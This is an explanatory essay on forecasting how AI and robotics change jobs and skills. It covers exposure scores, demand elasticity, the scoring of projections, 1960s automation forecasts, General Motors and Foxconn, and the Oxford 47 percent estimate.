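# Forecasting which jobs and skills AI and robotics will change, and how reliable executives' predictions are

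## What a forecast about jobs and skills claims, and how it is scored

Forecasts about automation and work predict which jobs and skills machines will change, how much and how soon. Economists, engineers, government agencies and executives (people who run a company or one of its main functions) have all made them. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that unemployment would arise if people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. People have since had similar worries about computers, industrial robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasts influence which courses students choose, how companies plan hiring and what retraining governments pay for.

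Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, found that published estimates of the jobs at risk worldwide over the next decade or so ranged from 10 million to 800 million. Both figures came from one report by the consultancy McKinsey. Its slow and fast scenarios differed in how quickly companies would develop and adopt the technology, which is a separate matter from what the technology can do.

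Official statistics group jobs with similar tasks into occupations. Most research on the subject divides each occupation into its tasks, which are single pieces of work such as reading a scan or answering a customer's question. An occupation's exposure is the share of those tasks that a technology could do or speed up. A high exposure score does not necessarily mean that anyone will lose a job.

### From capability to employment

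As Lee (2026) argues in *Position*, a usable forecast of AI's effect on labour has to specify an outcome, a level of aggregation (one worker, a firm, a whole country) and a horizon (the time between the forecast and the date it applies to). The possible outcomes form a chain, which the invented forecasts below illustrate for customer-service agents.

| Link | Invented forecast for 2030 | Evidence that would settle it |
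|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system can answer 80 percent of customers' questions as well as a trained agent | A test on real questions |
| Adoption | Half of large retailers use such a system | A survey of firms |
| Tasks within a job | Agents spend most of their day on disputes that the system cannot resolve | Records of working time |
| Employment in an occupation | The number of agents is 20 percent lower than in 2025 | Official occupational statistics |
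| Total employment | The share of adults in work is two points lower than in 2025 | A national labour survey |
| Skills | Most advertisements for agents list negotiation as a requirement | A sample of job advertisements |

The forecast in any row can come true while the one in the next row fails. Whether a company adopts a capable system depends partly on cost. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a company that gives each task to whichever worker or system is cheaper after allowing for risk. A system that is cheap to run can still be the more expensive choice if its errors expose the company to legal trouble or damage its reputation. A system that was expensive to build can become the cheaper choice once the company spreads the expense over enough uses. According to Wolters, reprogramming a robot for a slightly different task costs a lot,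 so a company with cheap labour and unpredictable orders may sensibly keep people on work that a machine could do.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large survey of AI researchers in which the forecast date depended heavily on the question. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which Sarma and colleagues interpret as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, it was 2116. A newspaper could report either date as the year machines take over work. Wording explains some of the difference, since changes in framing alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

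In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) deliberately separated questions about AI capabilities in 2030 from questions about the economy. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The economists on average gave a 61 percent probability to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet the median respondent in every group expected only a small decline in labour force participation (the share of adults who work or look for work), about what an ageing population would produce anyway. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was over how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less was over how fast AI would improve. These beliefs may all be mistaken, but they suggest that an excellent record of forecasting AI capabilities does not by itself make someone an authority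 on employment forecasts.

Many estimates of job losses rest on an assumption about how automating tasks affects jobs. The McKinsey report assumed that if machines could take over 10 percent of the hours in an occupation, 10 percent of its jobs would go. Employers have other options, such as giving the freed hours to different work or selling more. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness in exposure scores, which treat the present way of working as fixed even though an important technology often leads a company to reorganise the work and drop some tasks altogether. The scores also leave out prices, wages and investment costs, and researchers have never agreed on whether a high score means that an occupation will shrink, that it will change or that its workers will need retraining.

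Accurate forecasts of how robots affect employment can point in opposite directions depending on whether they cover a firm, an industry or a whole economy. Among French manufacturers that Wolters discusses, firms that bought robots gained employment while competitors without robots lost it. Across the industry, a rise of 20 percentage points in robot adoption was associated with a 1.6 percent fall in employment. In Germany, each additional robot was associated with two fewer manufacturing jobs, but growth in services offset the loss and total employment did not change.

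The skills employers want can change even when the number of jobs does not. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that job advertisements in China have shifted towards creativity and problem-solving and away from documentation and design. The effect on pay depends on which part of a job AI takes over. If AI removes the simpler tasks, the remaining job requires more expertise, fewer people qualify and wages tend to rise. If it makes the expert part easy, more people can do the job and wages tend to fall, though employment may grow.

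### Displacement, cheaper products and new work

Displacement is the loss of work when a machine takes over tasks people did. It can happen without layoffs. In the German factories, existing workers were more likely than others to stay employed, and the loss came as fewer openings for young people. A forecast of layoffs would have been wrong there, even though robots did reduce manufacturing employment.

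Customers buy more when prices fall, which works against displacement. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill half of a job. Those tasks now take 0.25 of the job's original time and the rest still take 0.5, so each unit of output needs 0.75 of the labour it did before. If labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and competition forces the whole saving into the price, the price also falls to 0.75 of its original level.

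What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*: roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. With a constant elasticity, the quantity sold becomes 0.75^(−*e*) of its former level. Employment is labour per unit multiplied by units sold:

0.75 × 0.75^(−*e*) = 0.75^(1−*e*)

The table sets every starting value at 100.

| Elasticity *e* | Price | Quantity sold | Employment |
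|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 115 | 87 |
| 1 | 75 | 133 | 100 |
| 2 | 75 | 178 | 133 |

The job's exposure is 50 percent in every row, and the same technology is used in the same way, but employment falls by 13 percent, stays the same or rises by 33 percent.

The break-even elasticity of exactly 1 depends on the assumptions. If fees for the AI system or higher profits keep the price from falling below 85, employment drops to 88 at an elasticity of 1 and reaches only 104 at an elasticity of 2. Keeping everyone in work would then require an elasticity of nearly 1.8.

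The formula is a special case of the model in Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), which helps explain why an industry's employment can grow and later shrink while its productivity keeps rising. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, and employment grew because people bought a hundred times as much cloth. In the later twentieth century, productivity kept rising but the jobs disappeared. Bessen's rough estimates put the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. Elasticity fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. While cloth is expensive, a price cut lets buyers use it for many things they could not afford before, but once they have enough clothes and curtains, a further cut sells little more. Rapid technical progress therefore does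 not by itself imply job losses, and where demand is elastic enough and people still do part of the work, faster progress leads to faster hiring.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) suggests that a demand elasticity above 1 may not be enough to prevent job losses. The paper simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for positions. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula would give a 15 percent gain in employment, and by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4. Firms that can expand put AI into new positions, while those that cannot use it to replace staff. As in Bessen's work, more elastic demand is better for employment, but the two differ on how elastic it must be to prevent job losses.

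Demand does not protect workers when a machine takes over their entire job, but this has rarely happened. Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others disappeared for different reasons, as telegraph operators did when customers stopped using the telegraph. Bessen limited the argument to the next ten or twenty years, since markets may become saturated and AI may automate whole jobs more often. The assumption that AI would mostly automate parts of jobs was based on what AI could do in the late 2010s, and AI has become much more capable since.

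New work, meaning new tasks and occupations that people are hired to do, also adds to employment. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a database of eight decades of American job titles in which most current employment is in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is compatible with Bessen's long-lived census categories, because new specialities can develop within an old category as well as outside it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues knew of no academic work that systematically tries to predict new occupations, and Bessen observes that past predictions of technological unemployment consistently missed the major new sources of demand. An employment forecast that starts from today's tasks can therefore count the work that machines might take, but it leaves out work that does not exist yet.

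### Quantity, date and baseline

Scoring a forecast requires a quantity that someone will measure, a date, and a baseline forecast, which is a simple rule such as "no change" that the forecast must beat to be useful. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) meets all these conditions with its ten-year projections of employment by occupation, and it later evaluates their accuracy. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* of April 2026 covers 2014 to 2024.

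BLS correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86 percent of the time. But predicting growth for every group would have been right about 82 percent of the time, because 18 of the 22 major groups grew. BLS compares its projections with a harder baseline, which assumes that each occupation keeps its existing share of total employment. The projections were more accurate than this baseline for 475 detailed occupations, so the agency's expertise added something, but the baseline was more accurate for 345, or about two in five.

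Bias is the average error, where each error is the expected figure minus the actual one. If a forecaster expects employment in four occupations to grow by 5, 8, 2 and 9 percent, and the actual figures are 2, 6, 3 and 5, the errors are +3, +2, −1 and +4. The bias is +2 percentage points, so this forecaster tends to expect too much growth. A bias of zero would not prove skill, since errors of +20 and −20 cancel out. BLS projected that occupations would grow by 6.5 percent on average, but they grew by 12.9 percent, an error of −6.4 points. The agency attributes this partly to the recovery from the 2008–09 recession and the expansion after the pandemic. Its projections of how employment would be divided among occupations were still moderately accurate.

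Forecasts of AI capability have also erred on the low side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that specialists and people with proven forecasting records underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, all standard tests for AI models. Correcting that bias would make the expected date of a capability earlier, but it would not provide an estimate of the elasticity of demand for the product.

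Calibration applies to forecasts that come with probabilities. Someone who gives each of twenty predictions a 70 percent chance is well calibrated if fourteen come true and overconfident if only ten do. A single prediction can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because a 70 percent forecast should fail three times in ten. This is a serious obstacle for long-range predictions about AI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks forecasts whose dates have passed. A single prediction can still receive a penalty, usually the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The penalty for a 70 percent forecast is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50 percent forecast always receives a penalty of 0.25, which makes it a natural baseline.

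A statement that AI "could" replace half of all paralegals can't be scored this way, because it is compatible with any outcome. The best-known estimate of this type, that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk, referred to jobs "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", as quoted by Wolters. To turn "could" into a forecast, the speaker would have to give, say, a 30 percent probability that official statistics for 2030 will count fewer than half as many paralegals as in 2025. A conditional forecast is better than a "could", but it can be scored only if the condition is met. Karger and colleagues' experts expected labour force participation to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and attributed about half of the fall to AI. If progress is slow, their forecast can't be tested.

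Even a precise forecast can become hard to score when the occupational categories used to measure the outcome change. US agencies revised the official list of occupations in 2010 and again in 2018, partly to capture emerging ones. For its review of the 2012–22 projections, BLS kept only the occupations that matched one to one between the two lists. This rule is reasonable, but it excludes occupations that split, merged or newly appeared, and technology may well have changed the work most in those.

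### Forecasts that alter what they predict

A forecast about jobs, unlike one about the weather, can make itself true or false, because it reaches the people whose decisions produce the outcome. If people widely believe that software will replace bookkeepers within ten years, students may avoid the subject, and after a few years firms may be unable to fill their vacancies. Some firms may then buy the software because of the shortage, and the number of bookkeepers would fall as predicted. Lee notes that labour shortages can drive investment in AI, so that employment affects adoption as well as the reverse. But the shortage might instead raise bookkeepers' pay and draw people back into training, which would keep the occupation at its old size and make the forecast wrong. A warning that prompts a government to retrain workers in time can also look like a false alarm afterwards.

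Executives have unusually direct influence over whether their own forecasts come true. A chief executive who predicts a smaller workforce can stop hiring, so the prediction is partly a plan, apart from any psychological or commercial reasons for making it. A scorer can still compare the forecast number with the final one, but that doesn't show whether the executive foresaw the effect of a technology or carried out a decision. To tell which, one would need to know how many people the company would have employed if its chief executive had predicted nothing.

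## Forecasts about factory automation from the 1960s to the 2010s

Official statistics can now show whether most of the predictions Americans made about automation in the early 1960s were right. At the time, factories were installing machines that regulated themselves, and offices were buying their first computers. US unemployment had risen from about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War in 1953 to above 5 percent, and many people blamed the machines. General Motors in the 1980s and Foxconn in the 2010s provide a different kind of test, because the people making those forecasts also ran the factories.

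### Press alarm in a recession

In February 1961, with 5.4 million Americans out of work, Time's *The Automation Jobless* listed industries that were producing more with fewer people. Chemical companies had cut production jobs by 3 percent since 1956 while increasing output by 27 percent. At the Census Bureau, 50 people had just done tabulations that took 4,100 people in 1950. The experts quoted were less worried about layoffs than about automation keeping the economy from creating enough new jobs. Many businessmen thought a healthy recovery would create all the jobs needed. Time reported that labour experts thought this too optimistic and feared that the number of permanently unemployed people would keep growing.

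The businessmen were closer to the truth, at least for the rest of the decade. Life magazine's July 1963 cover, reproduced in Thierer's *Can We Predict the Jobs & Skills Needed for the AI Era?* (2023), announced a "point of no return for everybody". In August 1964, Life's editorial *If the Machine Wants Our Jobs, Let's Buy It* treated the problem as academic for the time being because the economy was booming.

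Alarm about automation had followed the business cycle more closely than the spread of computers. In February 1965, *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet* (Robinson, 1965) counted at least 20,000 computers in general use outside government, with about 500 more arriving each month. Yet manufacturers had added more than a million production workers in three years, after manufacturing employment had fallen by nearly 300,000 in the three years before.

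Robinson also recalled that in 1957 and 1958 some academics had expected automation to push unemployment to 10 percent in 1965. Unemployment was 4.1 percent at the end of that year.

Some of the reassurance was also poorly argued. In the 1950s Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of US Steel, called fears of automation "just plain silly". His main example, in Time's *The Full Measure*, was the telephone industry, where the number of operators had grown by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950 despite the spread of dial phones. Fairless was right that the country would not run out of work, but automatic switching later eliminated most operators' jobs, and telephone operators became a standard example of displacement.

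### Snyder's 40,000 jobs a week

The most widely quoted number of the period came from John Snyder, president of US Industries, which made automation equipment. He said that automation was eliminating 40,000 American jobs a week. In 1963 Snyder attacked four "myths" about automation, which the Pacific Tribune, a left-wing Canadian newspaper, summarised in *Looking to the Future* (1964): that automation would not eliminate many jobs, that running and maintaining the machines would create new ones, that displaced workers could retrain for more skilled work, and that they could move to where jobs were. Snyder added that the count of people dismissed was too low because it left out "silent firings", the workers a company would have hired if it had not automated.

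Snyder's figure of 40,000 jobs a week comes to about 2.1 million a year, in an economy with roughly 70 million people at work. Robinson reported that Snyder had no meaningful statistics behind it. Economists at the Department of Labor agreed that 1.5 to 2 million jobs disappeared every year, but most of the losses had little to do with automation. Companies also went bankrupt, closed old factories and lost customers to rivals. Manufacturing had lost an average of 187,000 jobs a year during the 1950s, or about 3,600 a week. Across the economy, 2.5 to 3.5 million new jobs were appearing each year.

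Snyder's number therefore resembled a gross flow, the total of all jobs that end, but people read it as a net loss. The two can differ enormously. In 1964, average unemployment was 3.9 million, but 14.1 million people were out of work at some point and at least 8 million changed jobs. An economy with that much movement can lose two million jobs in a year and still end the year with more people employed.

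Other figures were just as inconsistent. George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, told its convention that machines were taking 80,000 jobs a week. The Harvard Crimson's *Toward Full Employment*, published in March 1963, gave 80,000 as the number of new jobs the country needed each week for workers displaced by machines and everyone entering the labour force.

The car industry provides some evidence on Snyder's other claims. Tom Kleene, writing beside Robinson in the Detroit Free Press, compared employment in 1964 with the record year of 1955. General Motors had 500,000 American employees, 4,000 fewer than in 1955, and Ford had 176,000, 8,600 fewer. Chrysler's workforce had fallen from 165,000 to 104,000. The manufacturers said that Chrysler had been badly overstaffed and that automation had little to do with its layoffs, though they had an interest in saying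 so. Together the three companies employed about 9 percent fewer people than in 1955, a far smaller decline than the collapse critics had predicted.

Snyder was wrong about maintenance, at least at General Motors. The company had one skilled tradesman for every ten production workers in the early postwar years and one for every six by 1965, partly because the equipment took more people to maintain. Snyder's fourth point has held up better. The people automation displaced were often older, poorly paid and unskilled, and many could not afford to move or face starting again somewhere unfamiliar.

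### A permanent jobless class, and machines that could do any work

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that cybernated industry could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, but that most people could buy goods only with income from a job. Workers displaced by machines would spend less, other companies would sell less, and still more people would lose their jobs. The committee concluded that a permanent jobless class was already forming. It also predicted that if cybernation worked as well in services as many authorities expected, the private sector would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

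The evidence that looked strongest was that private industry "through its own efforts" had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. *Automation and the State*, an essay in Commentary by one of the signatories, appears to give the breakdown behind this figure. Direct government employment accounted for 46 percent of the growth, government purchases for 19 percent, non-profit institutions for 16 percent and part-time jobs from private demand for 14 percent. Only the remaining 5 percent were full-time jobs that industry had created on its own. The 200,000 therefore left out every private part-time job and every job at a company that was growing because the government bought its products. The period also included two recessions, which made it a poor basis for forecasting the coming years.

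The numbers reflected a disagreement about what caused unemployment. If it was structural, meaning that the jobless lacked the skills modern industry needed, more spending would not help them. A tax cut would help if the cause was weak demand. The Commentary essay argued that unemployment was structural and compared the 1964 tax cut to lighting a match in Antarctica.

Unemployment fell from 5.4 percent in early 1964 to about 4 percent two years later, and it averaged 3.5 percent in 1969. The least educated workers gained most, although the structural account implied that they would gain least. During 1965 the unemployment rate of workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent, while the rate for college graduates fell from 1.5 to 1.4 percent.

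The Vietnam War may partly explain why the memorandum's forecast did not come true in the late 1960s. The committee had said that military and space spending was already holding unemployment down, and the war greatly increased military spending. But unemployment had dropped below 5 percent by February 1965, before the large American build-up in Vietnam began, so the war cannot explain the whole recovery.

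Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", as quoted in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020). No machine came close by 1985. The article suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about the timing, but the date was part of the forecast, and it would have misled anyone who used it to plan a career.

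Simon predicted what machines would be able to do, but he did not predict that they would cause mass unemployment. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he called automation a bogeyman and argued that scarcity would remain the world's economic problem for at least another generation. He was right about jobs even though he overestimated the machines by decades, while the Ad Hoc Committee made more modest assumptions about the machines and was wrong about jobs.

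### The 1966 commission

Congress responded to the alarm by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, made up of business leaders, union leaders and academics. Snyder was a member until he died in April 1965, when Thomas Watson Jr. of the computer maker IBM replaced him. The commission's *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) rejected both complacency and the idea that the country would soon be so productive that paid work would become obsolete.

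The commission began with statistics on output per hour of work, reasoning that any change in technology big enough to transform employment should appear there. In the private economy, output per hour had grown by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, growth had risen less, from 2 to 2.5 percent a year. Growth had clearly sped up, but the commission found no "sharp break" and expected none in the following decade.

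Its explanation of unemployment was mostly arithmetic. If each worker produces 2.8 percent more per year, the economy needs 2.8 percent more sales to keep the same number of people busy. If the labour force also grows by 1.9 percent a year, sales have to grow by that much as well. Average working hours were falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year, which spread the work a little further. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4 percent a year just to hold unemployment steady:

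2.8 + 1.9 − 0.35 ≈ 4.35 percent

The commission summarised its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Output grew by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960. The commission estimated that another 0.4 points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising in that period, when the labour force was growing more slowly. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year and unemployment fell.

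The arithmetic holds for any technology, but the reassuring conclusion assumes that demand can keep up with productivity growth and that people can still do the extra work this demand requires. Both assumptions held in the 1960s. If machines could do any work a person can do, as Simon expected, the second would no longer hold.

The commission was confident about the next ten years partly because new technology took a long time to spread. A study of 20 major innovations found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. Another study, of 12 innovations, found that half the firms in an industry took between 1 and 15 more years to copy the first adopter. Most inventions that would matter economically by 1976 should therefore already have been in commercial development in 1966, where a forecaster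 could find them. Half a century later, the McKinsey report also assumed slow adoption. According to Wolters, its model had automation products reaching half of their potential users 5 to 16 years after they became economical, an estimate based on older products such as airbags, colour televisions and dishwashers. AI software may not spread at the same rate as those products.

At the commission's request, BLS projected employment in 1975. It expected 88.7 million people to have jobs, 18.3 million more than in 1964. It also expected professional and technical work to grow by 54 percent, farm work to shrink, and the number of labourers to stay about the same. The official count for 1975 was 85.8 million, about 3 percent below the projection. The projection is hard to score because it assumed 3 percent unemployment, and unemployment averaged 8.5 percent in 1975, a recession year. It was still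 far closer than any forecast that work would disappear, since the country had gained roughly 16 million jobs over eleven years in which the use of computers spread.

The commission acknowledged that displacement caused hardship. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46 percent in seven years, and the number of farmers and farm workers had dropped from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many of those who left farming were Black workers with little schooling, and they reached the cities just as factories were cutting unskilled jobs. The commission recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work and a guaranteed minimum income for families. Five members, including Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, complained that the report still lacked urgency.

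### General Motors under Roger Smith

Roger Smith, who became chairman of General Motors in 1981, could order automation in his own factories, whereas the forecasters of the 1960s were mostly describing factories run by other people. Japanese carmakers were taking sales with cheaper and more reliable cars, and Smith expected robots and computers to close the gap. In 1982 General Motors founded a robot company, GMF Robotics, with the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc. General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment over the decade.

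General Motors opened an assembly plant on the border of Detroit and Hamtramck in 1985 to show what the strategy could do. By contemporary accounts, some of its robots sprayed paint on one another instead of on the cars, and the line often stood still while technicians looked for the fault. The company cut back its robot orders the following year, which hurt the whole American robot industry. General Motors' share of the US car market was much smaller at the end of the decade than at the start.

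General Motors had a useful comparison in NUMMI, a Toyota-managed joint venture that reopened a closed factory in Fremont, California, in 1984. Many of the old plant's workers returned, and the new managers relied more on Toyota's production methods than on advanced robots. James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared NUMMI with two other plants in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990).

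| Plant, 1987 | Hours of assembly work per car | Assembly defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Framingham | 31 | 135 |
| NUMMI, Fremont | 19 | 45 |
| Toyota, Takaoka | 16 | 45 |

These figures show how much a company could gain by reorganising the work, without the most advanced machinery. They do not measure how well General Motors' robots performed, because Framingham was a conventional plant. Smith had expected the equipment to deliver an improvement that depended largely on how people designed the cars, supplied the parts and dealt with faults.

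General Motors employed far fewer Americans in later decades, but it closed plants largely because it was losing customers, so the job losses do not show that the forecast about its robot programme was right. The disappointing automation probably contributed to the job losses by using up money that could have gone into better cars.

### Foxconn's million robots

In July 2011 Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, announced that the company would be using a million robots within three years. Foxconn assembles phones and computers for Apple and other brands, and it had about a million employees, most of them in China. Chinese wages were rising, and a series of workers' suicides in 2010 had drawn attention to conditions in Foxconn's factories. Gou had strong reasons to want his forecast to come true, and he had the authority to buy the robots.

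By 2016, Foxconn had installed tens of thousands of robots, a large number for one company but only a few percent of its target of one million by 2014.

Phone assembly proved difficult for the robots of the time. Industrial robots were most common in car factories, which weld and paint large rigid parts in much the same way for years. A phone contains tiny screws, soft cables and delicate connectors, and its design may change every year. Foxconn therefore had to pay to reprogram robots for almost every new model, whereas it could hire people for the busy months and let them go afterwards.

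Foxconn's workforce did shrink to below a million in the second half of the 2010s, although the company still employed well over half a million people. Robots replaced workers on some lines, and local officials in the Chinese city of Kunshan credited them with large staff reductions at a Foxconn factory there. But phone orders also fluctuated and some production moved elsewhere, so the number of jobs lost to robots cannot be worked out from the company's total. The workforce shrank, as Gou's announcement had implied, but Foxconn never installed the million robots that were supposed to cause the decline.

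### The places where robots did reduce employment

In 2015 BLS also projected that American manufacturing would keep losing jobs, with 814,000 fewer in 2024 than in 2014. Thierer counts this among the gloomy predictions that failed, because manufacturing added 620,000 jobs between 2011 and 2021. His period differs from the projection's and includes more of the recovery from the 2008–09 recession. His conclusion still holds, because manufacturers employed more people in 2024 than in 2014.

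Thierer also points to Amazon, which by its own account had installed more than 520,000 robotic drive units in its warehouses by 2022 while adding over a million jobs. This is good evidence that a company can automate and hire at the same time. But Amazon's figures don't count jobs at the shops that lost customers to it, just as the growth of French manufacturers that bought robots did not reveal the losses at their competitors.

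Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo avoided this problem in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) by comparing whole local labour markets in the United States, mainly between 1990 and 2007. They calculated each area's exposure to robots by combining the number of robots each industry added per thousand workers with the area's mix of industries before the robots were installed. If carmakers add 30 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, an area with 10 percent of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 3 robots per thousand workers, and an area without car plants has none. The measure is based on robots that companies installed, unlike newer scores, which estimate what robots might be able to do.

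Acemoglu and Restrepo had to account for the possibility that American companies bought robots because their industries were already in trouble, in which case the jobs would have gone anyway. They therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, which reflects advances in the technology more than the problems of any American town. They also found that the most exposed areas had not been declining faster than others before 1990.

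Employment and wages fell in the exposed areas relative to the rest of the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The local comparison is more certain than an estimate for the whole country, which also needs assumptions about trade between areas, because cheaper cars from Michigan benefit buyers in Texas. The German research described earlier found that growth in services made up for the lost factory jobs, so the same machines can have different effects in different economies.

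The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. A fall of 0.2 points in the employment rate is tiny compared with the 10 percent unemployment that forecasters in the 1950s expected, and a recession can lower the rate several times as much in a year. But the losses were concentrated in manufacturing areas, especially those that made cars, and among people whose next job was likely to pay less. Snyder's figure of 40,000 a week was a bad estimate for the nation, but he also warned that displaced workers often could not move to where the jobs were, and people in these manufacturing areas still faced that difficulty forty years later.

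## The Oxford estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known automation forecast of the 2010s, covered the whole US economy, not only factories. It estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Frey is an economist and Osborne a machine-learning researcher, both at the University of Oxford. By August 2019 other works had cited the paper more than 4,100 times (Coelli and Borland, 2019, *Behind the headline number*), and researchers had applied its risk scores to Germany, Japan, South Africa and dozens of developing countries.

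Economists at the time usually sorted work by how routine it was, and expected computers to take over only the tasks for which a programmer could write down rules. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave the example of a left turn against oncoming traffic, for which they could hardly imagine anyone discovering the rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that the old division no longer held. Machine-learning software finds patterns in data and does not need written rules, so they argued that engineers could automate almost any task given enough data, unless it ran into one of a few engineering "bottlenecks".

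### From 70 labels to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne took their data from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and requirements of each occupation. They matched it to the official list of occupations and dropped those without data, which left 702 occupations covering about 97 percent of American jobs.

Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. They worked with a group of machine-learning researchers and drew on a workshop at Oxford. The group read each job description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, assuming enough data was available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. The 37 occupations labelled 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and the 33 labelled 0 included nurses, lawyers and plumbers.

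Next they picked nine job characteristics from O*NET to represent the bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | Job characteristics |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; working in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

O*NET rates how much of each characteristic an occupation requires. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible requires a medium level, and open-heart surgery requires a high level.

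The third step used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. From an occupation's nine ratings it calculates a number *f*, which can be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive, and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an *f* of 3 gives 0.95 and an *f* of −3 gives 0.05. Frey and Osborne calculated *f* with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives similar values to occupations with similar ratings. It also lets the effect of one characteristic depend on the others, which a simpler model would not.

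The researchers tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked them in the right order about 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the simpler model. This is a good result, but it shows only that the labels followed a pattern. The test used the researchers' own labels as the correct answers, so it would not have detected a consistent mistake in the labelling.

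The classifier then scored all 702 occupations, from 0.0028 for recreational therapists to 0.99 for telemarketers. These included the original 70, and some of their scores contradicted their labels. The group had labelled surveyors automatable, but they scored 0.38, while managers in transport, storage and distribution scored 0.59 despite being labelled not automatable.

Finally, Frey and Osborne called a score above 0.7 high risk and a score below 0.3 low risk, and counted the people employed in each band in 2010. They found 47 percent of workers in the high band, 19 percent in the medium band and 33 percent in the low band. Most workers in transport, production and office support were in the high band, along with many in sales and services.

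### A capability forecast without a date

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent is a forecast of the share of US jobs that technology could become capable of doing. They wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," and gave no firmer date than "perhaps a decade or two". They left out future wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and did not examine how many people an industry might hire if automation made it more productive.

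Many readers took the Oxford estimate for an employment forecast. *Oops* (2022), by Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, described it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of US jobs. A US government study from the same year compared it with actual job losses. Parts of the Oxford paper encouraged this reading. The paper suggested that the scores could serve as a "rough timeline", with machines likely to replace workers in high-scoring occupations "relatively soon", and it described a first wave of automation followed by a plateau.

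The forecast looked a decade or two ahead from 2013, to 2023 or 2033, and the later date has not yet arrived. Even in 2033, the forecast will be hard to score. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that one can judge whether an occupation is truly automatable only after someone has automated it, "at some indeterminate point in the future". A proper test would have to try machines on every task in each occupation, whether or not any employer wanted to use them.

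The forecast already looks weak on creative work. Writers scored 0.04 and mathematicians 0.05, and the paper considered it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades. Writing and mathematics are among the areas where AI has since advanced fastest. The paper also predicted that "even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable" and that algorithms would eventually write better programs than people do, yet developers of application software scored only 0.04. The classifier worked from the nine ratings, so the paper's predictions about programming could not affect that score unless the researchers had labelled the occupation by hand.

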